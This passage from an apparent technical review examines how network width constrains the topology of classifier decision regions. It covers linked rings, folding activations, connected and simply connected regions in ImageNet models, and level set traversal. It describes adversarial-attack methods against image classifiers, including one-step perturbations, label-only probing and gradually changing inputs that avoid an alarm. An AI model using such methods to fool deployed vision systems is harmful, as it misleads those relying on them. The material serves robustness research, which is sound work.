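| Johnson | Approximating a function that has a level set with a bounded part | Monotonic, flat stretches allowed |
| Hanin and Sellke | Approximating every continuous function on a cube | ReLU |

Beise and colleagues describe the regions of each individual network, for two or more classes. They deduce from their theorem that width d is also too small for universal approximation with any strictly monotonic activation function. Johnson's theorem concerns the boundary and also covers the functions that narrow networks can approach in the limit. Only Hanin and Sellke show that adding one unit per layer removes the limitation.

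Johnson's result and Hanin and Sellke's both require an approximation to be close at every point. The limits change if the error only has to be small on average. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, found that ReLU networks with one output still need width d + 1 when the average covers all of space. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, proved that width d is enough on a cube when there are two or more inputs. A network of width d that approximates an island still has a passage out of it, but the passage can be so thin that it hardly affects the average error. Below width d, the first layer ignores at least one direction completely, and *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) uses this to show that such a network cannot approximate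 the squared distance from a point even on average. Test accuracy is also an average, so a network of width d can score close to 100% while an attacker who knows its weights can still find the passage.

One extra unit is not always enough if the network has only one hidden layer. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, prove that with d + 1 ReLU units in one hidden layer, a decision region has at most one bounded part, or island, apart from exceptional choices of the decision threshold. With two inputs and three units, each unit switches on along a line, and three lines in general position meet in three corners. The output is linear between the lines, so it reaches its highest value within an island at a corner, which means every island contains a corner. The output is also linear along the segment joining any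 two corners. If it is above the threshold at both corners, it is above the threshold along the whole segment, so the two corners belong to the same island. Three ReLU units in one layer can therefore enclose one of the two blue rectangles, but not each of them separately.

### Training on nested spheres

Johnson trained two small networks to separate a cluster of points from a ring of points of another class around it. The network with six layers of two units bent its boundary almost all the way around the cluster but always left a narrow gap. The network with a single layer of three units easily enclosed the cluster in a rounded triangle.

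Beise and colleagues ran a much larger test on two nested spheres, the outer with twice the radius of the inner. They used input dimensions d of 2, 3, 8 and 20, and ReLU networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers and either d or d + 1 units in every layer. They trained each of these 24 combinations 100 times, on ten million points per sphere. They counted a run as a success only if the network classified all five million test points correctly.

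No network of width d succeeded. Some networks of width d + 1 did, but in 8 and 20 dimensions some settings of that width failed in all 100 attempts. Training in 20 dimensions was evidently difficult even where a solution exists, so the failures at width d are most convincing in low dimensions. The theorem also does not rule out a perfect score on a finite test set, because the passage could lie between the test points. On a circle, 2.5 million points leave almost no room for this, but on a sphere in 20 dimensions they are far apart.

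The limit did not appear in the same researchers' tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the handwritten letters of EMNIST, where networks far narrower than the input fitted every training image. These networks had two to five hidden layers of equal width and trained for up to 500 passes through the data. Accuracy fell sharply only below a width far smaller than the input dimension of 784. The researchers did not consider test images because they wanted to know only what the networks could fit. The theorem holds for these networks too, so apparently no digit class surrounds another so completely that every path out passes through training images.

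### Two linked rings

A narrow network can also be unable to separate two classes when neither surrounds the other. For example, suppose one class is the ring of points (cos t, sin t, 0) in three-dimensional space and the other is the ring of points (1 + cos s, 0, sin s). The second ring passes through the flat disc inside the first at (0, 0, 0) and returns outside it at (2, 0, 0), so the rings are joined like two links of a chain. The linking number counts such passages, with a plus or minus sign for their direction, and here it is 1 or −1. It stays the same however the rings move or bend, as long as they never touch each other.

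The connectedness and unboundedness theorems do not rule out a correct classification of the rings. The first ring's region could be a thick tube around it with an arm that reaches to infinity, which would leave both regions connected and unbounded. However, Ren and Lim prove in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that a feedforward network of width 3 cannot separate the rings at any depth if its activation functions are continuous and monotonic.

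To classify the rings correctly, the network has to bring them to opposite sides of a plane in its last hidden layer. There each ring could shrink to a point on its own side, so their linking number would be 0. Some layer would have to change the number from ±1 to 0. No layer may let the rings touch on the way, since later layers cannot separate two points that have become the same. Ren and Lim check each operation in turn:

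- An invertible weight matrix can stretch, turn or reflect space, which changes at most the sign of the linking number.
- An increasing activation function keeps the order of values within each coordinate. Points of different rings differ in some coordinate, and if every point slides in a straight line to its new position, the smaller value stays smaller until the end. The rings do not collide on the way, so the number stays the same. A decreasing function adds only a reflection.
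- A weight matrix without full rank flattens space along some direction. If the flattened rings did not touch, one of the original rings could slide away along that direction without hitting the other, which is impossible for linked rings. So the flattened rings have to touch.

The theorem extends to closed shapes in d dimensions whose dimensions add up to d − 1. The simplest case is a point inside a circle in the plane, with dimensions 0 and 1, so the theorem covers nested classes as well as linked ones. *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks* (Yang, 2025) reaches the same conclusion differently, by treating the ReLU as the end state of a continuous flow that moves negative coordinates towards zero.

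### Pixels or intrinsic dimension

After reporting their results on real images, Beise and colleagues asked whether the relevant threshold might be the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the data manifold. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) cites estimates of at most about 40 for the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

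If the data lie on a flat k-dimensional subspace, the network behaves there like one with only k inputs, so width k cannot enclose a class within the subspace, but width k + 1 can. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2024), in *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks*, also show where the regions join. They append a zero to every data point, which places d-dimensional data on a flat sheet in d + 1 dimensions. A ReLU network of width d + 1, no wider than its new input, then separates the classes with a curved surface that passes above the sheet at one class and below it at the other. For the red disc and the blue ring, the surface forms a hill over the disc, and everything under the surface is red. The red region is enclosed within the sheet, but below the sheet it continues underneath the blue ring. A blue point that moves straight down off the sheet therefore turns red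 once it passes the surface.

The width needed to separate curved data depends on more than its intrinsic dimension. A ring has intrinsic dimension 1, yet width 3 is too little for two linked rings. A theorem by Hassler Whitney helps give an upper limit. Almost every linear projection of a smooth, closed k-dimensional manifold into 2k + 1 dimensions keeps all its points distinct. A first layer can perform this projection, and by Hanin and Sellke's result, layers of width 2k + 2 can then separate any classes that do not touch. For rings this gives a width of 4, one more than the width that fails. For k = 40 it gives 82, about a tenth of the pixel count of an MNIST image. Real images lie only near a manifold, and training may not find such a solution, but this limit makes the success of narrow networks on MNIST less surprising.

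### Folding

The proof for linked rings fails if a layer can fold space. The absolute value does this, because it sends both −1 and 1 to 1 and reverses the order of negative numbers. Applied to the first coordinate, it turns the first ring into the half-circle (|cos t|, sin t, 0). The second ring does not change, because its first coordinate, 1 + cos s, is never negative. The first ring now runs back and forth along the half-circle without going round the second ring, so the linking number is 0.

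Separating the rings with a plane takes one more step. Replacing x₁ by 1 − x₁ and then taking the absolute value of every coordinate gives (1 − |cos t|, |sin t|, 0) and (|cos s|, 0, |sin s|). The expression x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at most 0 on the first ring and at least 1 on the second.

Several common components can fold in this way:

- A residual layer with ReLUs can compute the absolute value exactly, since |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x).
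- The GELU, an activation function common in transformers, is not monotonic. It falls to about −0.17 near −0.75 and then rises.
- Attention, the mechanism by which transformers mix pieces of their input, uses weights that depend on the input itself. Ren and Lim construct a small attention layer whose output is V-shaped near zero.

Hanin and Sellke point out that if skip connections link every layer directly to the input and the output, even hidden layers one unit wide can approximate any continuous function, because each unit of a single wide layer can become a layer of its own. But not every network with skip connections can fold its input. Reversible residual networks and normalising flows are invertible by design, so they preserve the linking number.

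Ren and Lim trained networks of width 3 on 6,000 points from two slightly thickened linked rings, with 30 random starts for each depth. The best plain ReLU network classified 92.8% of held-out points correctly. Adding layers lowered the average accuracy from 84.3% with 3 layers to 50.3% with 20, which is no better than guessing. The best GELU networks with 5 to 12 layers reached 100%, although the average was about 90%. With skip connections, the best ReLU network reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8, and the averages were between 96.6% and 98.5%.

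Ren and Lim also measured the smallest distance between the two rings after each layer, which was 0.83 at the start. In a plain ReLU network, it fell to 0.06 after the first layer and to 0 after the second, meaning the rings intersected. In a residual network, which adds skip connections, it fell to 0.38 and then grew to 3.73.

The results are less clear in higher dimensions. For one pair of linked spheres in five dimensions, the best plain ReLU network of width 5 reached 98.6% and the best GELU network 98.8%. With 50 such pairs, they reached 80.2% and 84.8%. Adding skip connections raised the ReLU result only to 80.9%, although in theory networks with skip connections can fold just as well. Training evidently does not always make full use of a network's ability to fold.

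The same is true of extra width. In seven dimensions, with ten pairs of linked spheres, width 8 is enough in theory, but plain ReLU networks needed several times that:

| Width | 7 | 8 | 14 | 21 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 87.9% | 86.7% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

### Photographs and current architectures

Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where each photograph has 3,072 values. They projected the images onto the three directions in which they vary most and searched for linked loops between classes. They found links between deer and dogs in 91% of the runs and between frogs and ships in 18%. They then trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, with at most 3,072 values in every layer and no skip connections. On deer and dogs, three non-monotonic activation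 functions gave accuracies of 90.1% to 90.8%, and four monotonic ones gave 87.4% to 89.6%. On frogs and ships, the best function of each kind gave almost the same accuracy, at 97.9% and 97.8%. Adding skip connections removed the difference on deer and dogs.

Ren and Lim call this evidence correlational, and it is weak. The best activation functions of the two kinds differ by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs, or about 24 of the 2,000 test images. The projection can also create links absent from the original images. When Ren and Lim used random projections instead, even frogs and ships were linked in 11 of 20. More fundamentally, two shapes can be linked in 3,072 dimensions only if their own dimensions add up to at least 3,071. If each class has an intrinsic dimension of 40 or less, the sum is at most 80, so the theorem gives no reason to expect monotonic functions to do worse in layers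 this wide. The gap more likely comes from differences in how well the networks train.

The width theorems apply directly to few current architectures, because most transformers and residual networks can fold, and convolutional networks are often wider than their input. The relevant width of a convolutional layer is the total number of values it produces, so a first layer with 64 channels at full resolution is about 21 times as wide as a three-channel colour image. Large networks do contain narrow layers, such as the bottleneck of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Wider layers before a bottleneck may separate two linked classes, but if the classes are still linked when they reach it, later monotonic layers of the same width cannot separate them. For narrow layers, Ren and Lim recommend a non-monotonic activation function, a skip connection, attention,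 or a wider layer just before the narrow one.

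## Rotated digits: an attack along the path between two parts of a class

The connectedness theorem guarantees that certain narrow networks connect the separate parts of a class, but the connection may run through inputs that no camera could produce. To test whether an attacker could exploit such a connection with real images, Nguyen and colleagues made a set of digit images in which one class has two separate parts. They trained a narrow network on it and looked for a path between the two parts that passes close to images of the other class.

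### One digit in two classes

All the images are rotations of a single handwritten 1 from MNIST. The red class contains rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction, and the blue class contains rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. Each class has 2,000 training images, and none has an angle between 5 and 15 degrees. The angle alone determines the image, so the data lie on a curve in the 784-dimensional space. Along this curve, red lies between the two parts of blue, as it did in the three rectangles of the two-unit network.

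The network has two outputs and one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLUs, the same width as the input. It classified every training image correctly. If the weights have full rank, which trained weights practically always do, the theorem applies and the blue region must be connected.

This network has 617,010 parameters, about 154 for each training image, so it is narrow but not under-parameterised. The hidden layer's weights account for 784 × 784 = 614,656 of them. Adding one more hidden unit would add only 787 parameters, an increase of 0.13%, but the theorem would no longer apply to the network.

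### Building the path

The path starts at a source image, a 1 tilted to one side, and ends at a target image, a 1 tilted to the other, both from the blue class. Between them is an image from the red class that Nguyen and colleagues altered slightly so that the network labels it blue. They used an ordinary one-step attack, which brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount, whichever raises the probability of blue. The altered image still looks like a nearly upright 1 to a person.

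Two straight segments connect the three images. The point a fraction λ of the way along the first segment is

(1 − λ) · source + λ · altered image

so each pixel is a weighted average of the corresponding pixels at the two ends. The digit does not rotate along the path. Halfway along the first segment, a tilted 1 and an upright 1 appear on top of each other, each at half brightness. Averages of valid brightness values are also valid, so a segment between two valid images never leaves the pixel range. The path that the theorem's proof constructs has no such guarantee.

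Nguyen and colleagues divided each segment into 10,000 equal steps and checked the network's output at each one. The network's label was blue at every step from source to target. They print the image and the network's confidence at every tenth of each segment, and the confidence is always 0.99, including for the altered red image.

The label could change and change back between two neighbouring points, but this is very unlikely. Two valid images are at most 28 apart, so neighbouring points are at most 0.0028 apart. With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 means a gap of about 4.6 between the logits. To close and reopen within 0.0028, this gap would have to change at a rate of more than 3,000 per unit of distance. By comparison, the score of the classifier with 784 weights of ±0.1, described in the first section, changes by at most 2.8 per unit of distance.

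The smallest logit gap along a straight line can also be found exactly. Each leaky ReLU changes slope at most once along the line, so the gap consists of at most 785 straight pieces, and its smallest value must be at the end of one of them. Computing the gap at these points would take fewer evaluations than the 10,000 steps.

### Ten digits and 200 units

The second test used all ten MNIST digits and a 159,010-parameter network whose one hidden layer has 200 leaky ReLUs. The source and target are two images of a 5, and the image between them is an altered image of another digit. The table gives the probability of "5" along the two segments.

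| Fraction of the segment | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source to altered image | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Altered image to target | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This result is weaker than the one for the rotated digit. A system that rejected inputs with a top probability below 0.9 would reject the altered image itself. On the second segment the probability of "5" falls to 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for the other nine digits. The label is still "5" there only if none of them exceeds 0.45, and the printed numbers do not show whether one does. The dip probably occurs because the alteration fades before enough of the target digit has appeared. A fifth of the way along, the image contains 80% of the alteration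 and 20% of the target.

The earlier extension of the theorem to confidence still implies that the network has a better path than this one. There is a path from the source through the altered image to the target on which the probability of "5" is always at least 0.82. There is also a path, which need not pass through the altered image, on which the probability stays at about 0.99. Either path may require brightness values below 0 or above 1.

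A hidden layer of width 200 also computes only 200 weighted sums of the 784 pixels, so an image can change in at least 584 independent directions without affecting any logit. An attacker could start with a 5 and move towards a picture of a 4 in only these directions, and the network's confidence in "5" would not change. If the weighted sums were random, this would remove about half of the distance between the two images, since the fraction remaining would be about √(200/784) ≈ 0.51. Trained weights are not random, and some pixels might leave the valid range, so the real figure could be quite different. The weakness itself follows from having fewer units than inputs, and the 784-unit network has no such directions if its weights have full rank. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports that large vision models also have paths of nearly constant confidence.

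### Does the join have to pass close to red?

The theorem guarantees some path between the two parts of blue, but not one through an image that looks red. The experiment found such a path because it used the one-step attack. Similar attacks also work on classifiers that do not join separate parts of a class, so the theorem does not explain why a blue-labelled image lies so close to a red one.

Once the altered image exists, the theorem implies that it must be connected to every other blue input in this network, whereas in a wider network it could lie in an isolated blue region.

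A rough calculation shows that the join could have stayed well away from red. The calculation treats the 1 as a fully bright bar, 3 pixels wide and 20 long, and scores each image by the total brightness of the 60 pixels that the upright bar covers. The upright bar scores 60, and the score falls to about 51 at a rotation of 5 degrees, about 34 at 15 degrees, and lower still at 20 degrees. A classifier that labels images red above a score of 43 and blue below it therefore gets both classes right.

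This classifier has a flat boundary, so its blue region is connected. Every image on the straight line from a bar tilted left to a bar tilted right is blue, with a score of at most 34, and the image halfway along is a faint X. To turn even the red images closest to the boundary blue, an attacker would have to darken each of the 60 pixels by about 0.14 on average, several times the 0.03 that was enough against the classifier in the first section.

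Red is between the two parts of blue along the data curve, but the curve bends so much in pixel space that a flat boundary can cut off its middle. No straight line can do this for the three rectangles in the plane. A network with 784 leaky ReLUs could use the same solution, joining the two parts of blue through faint Xs rather than altered upright 1s. Training evidently produced a different boundary, and the theorem does not explain why.

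### Low capacity as a defence

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a classifier with little capacity is easier to manipulate, even though it cannot learn an intricate boundary. Only a classifier rich enough to represent the true class regions can avoid joining parts that should be separate. A narrow network may fit a finite training set perfectly and still leave a path between these parts that an attacker could use. They think the ideal regions for real problems are unlikely to be connected, so they recommend more units than inputs in at least the first hidden layer.

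They are right that perfect training accuracy does not rule out a join. But the network in their main experiment has 154 parameters per image, so the experiment doesn't test a low-capacity classifier. It shows instead that having many parameters gives no protection. For an idealised 1, the bar classifier needs only 60 equal weights and a threshold, and it is fairly hard to fool. Real digits vary far too much for a single template, so this example doesn't support simple classifiers in general, but it does show that a classifier can join two parts of a class and still keep its boundary at a reasonable distance from the data.

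Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested a different constraint, weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They trained MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each at several levels of weight decay, then attacked them with increasingly large one-step changes to the images. Average confidence on the altered images differed clearly between the levels, and the researchers linked larger weights to higher confidence. But the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so no level was consistently the most robust. Penalizing large weights seems to make wrong answers less confident without reliably making them rarer. All the networks had the same width, so the experiment does not show whether narrowness matters.

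### A background class

An obvious objection is that the network has to classify every possible image as red or blue, even though rotated 1s occupy a tiny part of the image space. One could add a background class for everything else, but Nguyen and colleagues reply that a network would then need disconnected regions even more, and therefore at least 785 units in some layer.

The argument is stronger with a background class than with red and blue alone, because the faint X should then be labelled "background", which makes the bar classifier's join an error. Blue should consist of two small regions with background between them. A network that meets the theorem's conditions cannot have such regions, however many background images it trains on.

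The path may, however, lie outside the pixel range, as in Beise and colleagues' example of a narrow network with a disconnected region inside a square. Also, at least 785 units are necessary, but they may not be enough. Grigsby and Lindsey's result in the previous section implies that, if a network has a single output that separates blue from everything else, 785 ReLUs in one hidden layer can enclose at most one of the two islands, except at exceptional thresholds. A wide network would also need training images from which to learn where the background is.

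### What an attacker gains from a path

An attacker who wants the network to label an upright 1 as blue needs only the altered image. The path does not help to find that image, because Nguyen and colleagues made it first, using full knowledge of the weights, and drew the segments afterwards. The attacker does not need a path to find variations on the image either. The network labels the altered image confidently, so sufficiently small changes in any direction do not change the label.

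A path could be more useful to an attacker who sees only the labels. They could start with a tilted 1, move it towards an upright 1 in small steps, and undo any step that changes the label. This works only if the blue region extends from the tilted 1 to somewhere near the upright one. An attacker could also feed a gradually changing image to a system that raises an alarm when the label changes, without triggering the alarm.

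Both attacks use only the segment from the source to the altered image. The segment from there to the target completes the path between the two parts of blue, but it brings the attacker no closer to red. Security therefore depends on how close the blue region comes to red images, and a disconnected blue region could come just as close.

### The missing wide network

Nguyen and colleagues compared networks of different widths on points in a plane, but they report no such comparison for the digits, so their results don't show that narrowness causes these paths. They also show too few paths to estimate how often an attacker would find one.

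A fair comparison would train networks of different widths, for example with 784, 785 and 1,568 hidden units, on the same images and attack them all in the same way. It would record how large a change makes each network classify a red image as blue, and how often the altered image connects to both parts of the blue class. The second measurement is difficult because a curved path may stay inside the blue region even when a straight one leaves it. If the wider networks were just as easy to fool and their altered images connected to both parts just as often, narrowness would explain little.

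Such paths seem to be common anyway. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified test images of ships stayed within the "ship" region, and paths of one or more straight lines connected every pair. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that, for networks trained on ImageNet, a mixture of two images from the same region has a probability of about 80% of staying in it. Finding two straight segments with a constant label is therefore not surprising in itself, although neither figure concerns lines to an altered image of another class.

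No later study appears to have repeated the path experiment with networks of different widths. Beise and colleagues varied the width in their MNIST tests but measured only the fit to the training images. The results still led them to question how much restrictions on connectedness matter in practice. *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?* is purely theoretical. It extends the theorem to deep ReLU networks, but only if the weights meet further conditions. For a layer with as many units as the one before it, one condition is that the inverse of the weight matrix has no negative entries. With 784 units, this inverse has 614,656 entries, so a trained network would almost never meet the condition.

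Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether joins cause adversarial examples. They hypothesized that a classifier builds "bridges" through uncertain territory to reach training images that are hard to connect with the rest of their class, and that adversarial examples lie on these bridges. They trained ten shallow classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs, identified the training images that all ten got wrong, and then trained a deeper network without these images. This network was more accurate on adversarial examples than one trained on all the images or one trained after removing the same number of images at random. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was slightly lower.

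The result fits the hypothesis, but it also has a simpler explanation. Images that ten classifiers get wrong may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and removing them could move the boundary away from the remaining images even if no bridge existed. Li and colleagues call their test indirect and acknowledge that locating a bridge in such a high-dimensional space is extremely difficult. They also tried letting each class form several clusters, so that the network would not need to connect them, but the network put almost all the images of a class into the same cluster. They consider connected regions partly useful, because a region that extends between the training images also lets a network recognise new images of the same class.

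## ImageNet classifiers: wide networks with connected regions and confident paths

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a layer wider than the input so that a network can keep the parts of a class separate. Many classifiers for colour photographs already have one. ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier usually receives each photograph as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. ResNet-50, a widely used residual network with 50 layers, first applies 64 filters at every second pixel in each direction. This produces 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 values, 5.3 times as many as the input.

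The connectedness theorem therefore does not apply to ResNet-50, which also breaks its conditions by using ReLUs and skip connections. The network could split each class into many separate regions, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does so after training.

### Paths between images with the same label

In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) tested whether classification regions are connected. They tried to build a path within a region between two images with the same label. The paper's original version, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, describes the method, which starts with a straight line between the images. If the label changes along the line, the program takes the midpoint and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that gives it the right label. This bends the line into two segments.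 The program checks sample points on each segment and repeats the procedure on any segment that still leaves the region.

The researchers applied this to CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, with 1,000 pairs of each of these kinds:

- two photographs with the same predicted label
- a photograph, and a photograph of something else altered so that the network gives it the same label
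- a photograph, and random static altered in the same way

They found a path for all 3,000 pairs, and the paths were nearly straight.

This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out small exceptions. If 0.3% of the pairs of one kind had no path between them, the test would still find paths for 1,000 pairs in a row about one time in 20. So roughly one photograph in 700 could lie in a separate region of its class without being detected. With 1,000 classes, each class also contributed only about one pair of each kind.

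Beise and Dias Da Cruz write that the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues explains this observation for networks whose layers never get wider. But CaffeNet gets wider at its first layer, which turns 154,587 inputs (227 × 227 × 3) into 290,400 values (96 × 55 × 55), so its regions must be connected for some other reason.

Measurements on two smaller networks, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, suggest one. Fawzi and colleagues found the 200 directions in which the decision boundary near the images curves most, and showed that noise in these directions affects the networks' labels much more than noise in the rest. When an image is changed at random, the part of the change in these directions has 25% of its total length, as expected for 200 directions out of 3,072. For an adversarial change to an image, computed for one of the networks, the figure was 64%, and for the difference between two photographs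 it was only 10%. Moving from one photograph to another therefore mostly changes the image in ways that hardly affect the label.

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) also found that images with similar predictions are generally connected, and that the paths are nearly straight in trained networks. As a more general reason, they conjecture that this connectivity is a geometric effect of high-dimensional spaces that occurs even in untrained networks, and that percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed cells join into clusters, can explain it.

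A rough calculation shows how having many dimensions could connect the regions. Suppose we divide image space into small cubes and give each cube one of 1,000 labels at random. In the plane, a square has four neighbours, and usually none of them shares its label. In 150,528 dimensions, a cube has 301,056 neighbours, and about 301 of them share its label, so practically all the cubes with a given label belong to one connected cluster. Trained networks do not assign labels at random, but the calculation suggests that we should expect connected regions in so many dimensions, whatever the width of the network.

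A connected region is not necessarily a mistake, since few people would object if a network labeled a blend of two pumas "puma". The paths to altered photographs and altered static are more worrying because they connect images of real pumas to images in which a person sees no puma. They are the ImageNet counterpart of the path between two tilted 1s through an altered upright 1.

### Filling loops

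A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. A loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Any two routes in such a region between the same two images can be deformed into each other without changing the label.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They took four images with the same predicted label, joined them into a loop with four paths built by Fawzi and colleagues' method, and tried to span the loop with a surface of images that all have that label. The surface starts as one four-sided patch. The program checks a grid of points on the patch and, if any has the wrong label, divides the patch into four smaller ones. It then nudges any new corner with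 the wrong label until it has the right one. It accepts a patch without checking its interior once all four corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level per pixel of each other, on a 256-level scale. If any patches have not been accepted after 14 rounds of division, the loop counts as unresolved.

They filled 1,000 loops, one for each label, in each of six ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. All 6,000 attempts succeeded, and none needed more than ten rounds. The loops also contain 24,000 paths between images with the same label, so the experiment extends the evidence for connected regions from CaffeNet to much newer networks. The average number of patches per loop varied widely between networks, with 15,644 for ResNet-50 and 4,462 for the transformer Swin-T.

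The researchers also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first layer of these networks is 21 times as wide as the input. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so they subtracted each logit's average to vary the labels. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks and 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted untrained ones. Before any division, the first patch had the right label at 82% of sampled points in the trained networks and 7% in the untrained ones. The adjustment changes the regions, so training may not account for the whole difference. Still, if training tended to break regions up, one would expect the trained networks to do worse.

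A method that accepts every loop in trained networks might be unable to detect holes, so Swaminathan and Akgün tested it on an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a flat ring in two of the 3,072 dimensions and unrestricted in the other 3,070. The method correctly left the loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but wrongly accepted the loop when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less.

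Changing each of the 150,528 colour values by half a grey level gives a total distance of about 0.76, the same as changing a single value by about three quarters of its full range. The real regions could have holes smaller than this. When the researchers checked two finished surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all of them inside patches that the program had accepted because they were small. The surfaces may also leave the range of valid pixel values.

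Loops cannot detect every kind of hole either. In three or more dimensions, a loop can slip past a ball-shaped hole, as a rubber band can slide off a football. The region for "goose" could therefore surround many separate groups of inputs with other labels and still pass the test.

### Counting regions along a line

These experiments suggest one region per class, but a different way of counting gives several. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew straight lines between random pairs of training images and counted the stretches with a constant label. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, the average number of stretches per line was 1.13 before training and 3.26 after. A line between images from different classes has at least two stretches if the network labels both images correctly, so with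 ten equally common classes the average must then be at least 1.9.

The extra stretches do not have to be separate regions. In the two-unit network at the start of this discussion of width, the line from (−2.5, 0) to (2.5, 0) passes through blue, then red, then blue again. Counting along the line gives three regions, but the plane has only two, because the blue parts meet above the red wedge. Li and colleagues make the same point about two-dimensional slices of a three-dimensional space. A slice can show parts of a region as separate because it leaves out the route between them. It can also miss a region entirely.

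Region counts therefore measure how often the label changes between images. Across networks trained with different settings, the count had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap between training and test error, so networks whose labels changed less often generalised better. This correlation appeared only late in training, and after 20 passes through the data it was still −0.53.

### Walking towards another image

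Connectedness is a poor measure of how far a class's region extends into images that people would label differently. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues studied this extent in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* with a method called level set traversal. A level set is the set of all images for which a network gives a class the same probability. The method starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image from another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high.

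At each step, the program computes the gradient g of the loss for "goose", which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small move at right angles to g leaves the loss, and so the confidence, almost unchanged. If d is the difference between the target and the current image, the program moves by

0.01 · (d − (d·g / g·g) g)

The bracketed term is d minus its component along the gradient. Each step therefore covers 1% of the remaining distance to the terrier, except in the direction that would affect the confidence most. Because the level set is curved, a step can still lower the confidence slightly, so the program adds a correction against the gradient of at most about half a grey level per colour value. It stops after 400 steps, or earlier if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

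The gradient rules out only one direction in 150,528, and the results suggest that this slows progress toward the target very little. A straight walk covering 1% of the remaining distance per step would reduce the distance about 20-fold between step 100 and step 400. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the measured distance fell about 18-fold. But without the small corrections, the final images differed from their targets by an average of 24 grey levels instead of 2.

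The researchers used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources and paired each with five random targets from other classes. They tested normal and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has altered, here by up to four grey levels per colour value. They measured the network's confidence in the source class along the straight line from each source image to the final image, and across triangles whose corners were a source image and two of its final images.

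| Network | Typical difference from target (grey levels) | Largest difference (grey levels) | Confidence at source | Mean on straight path | Mean over triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 2.0 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 190 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 2.8 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 209 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

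The typical difference is the root mean square over all colour values. For the normal ResNet-50, the final image looks practically identical to the terrier image, yet the network labels it "goose" almost as confidently as it labels the original goose image. The final images for the adversarially trained networks sometimes show faint traces of the source but look far more like the target.

The straight path is surprising because the program itself follows a curved one. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the straightness to the smoothing of corrections from step to step. They describe the set as star-like, with straight arms of high confidence running from one goose image towards terriers, meerkats, cleavers and every other target they tried. Confidence collapses even slightly past the final image on each arm. Between the arms, the normal ResNet-50 is much less confident, which is why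 its average confidence over the triangles is only 0.56. The path figures are also averages, so individual paths could still have short dips in confidence.

DeiT-S has a weakness in its first layer that ResNet-50 lacks. That layer cuts the photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and computes 384 weighted sums of each patch's 768 colour values. An image can therefore change in at least half of all directions without affecting anything the network computes, as with the 200-unit digit network. Later layers have about 300,000 values, which makes DeiT-S wide by the usual definition, but they cannot recover what the first layer discards. This weakness does not explain the results in general, because the program came even closer to its targets with ResNet-50.

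### Ordinary adversarial examples and the valley in between

The final image of a traversal is also an adversarial example, an image of a terrier that the network labels "goose". An ordinary attack produces such an image more directly, by starting from the terrier. The two kinds of image differ in how they connect to images of real geese.

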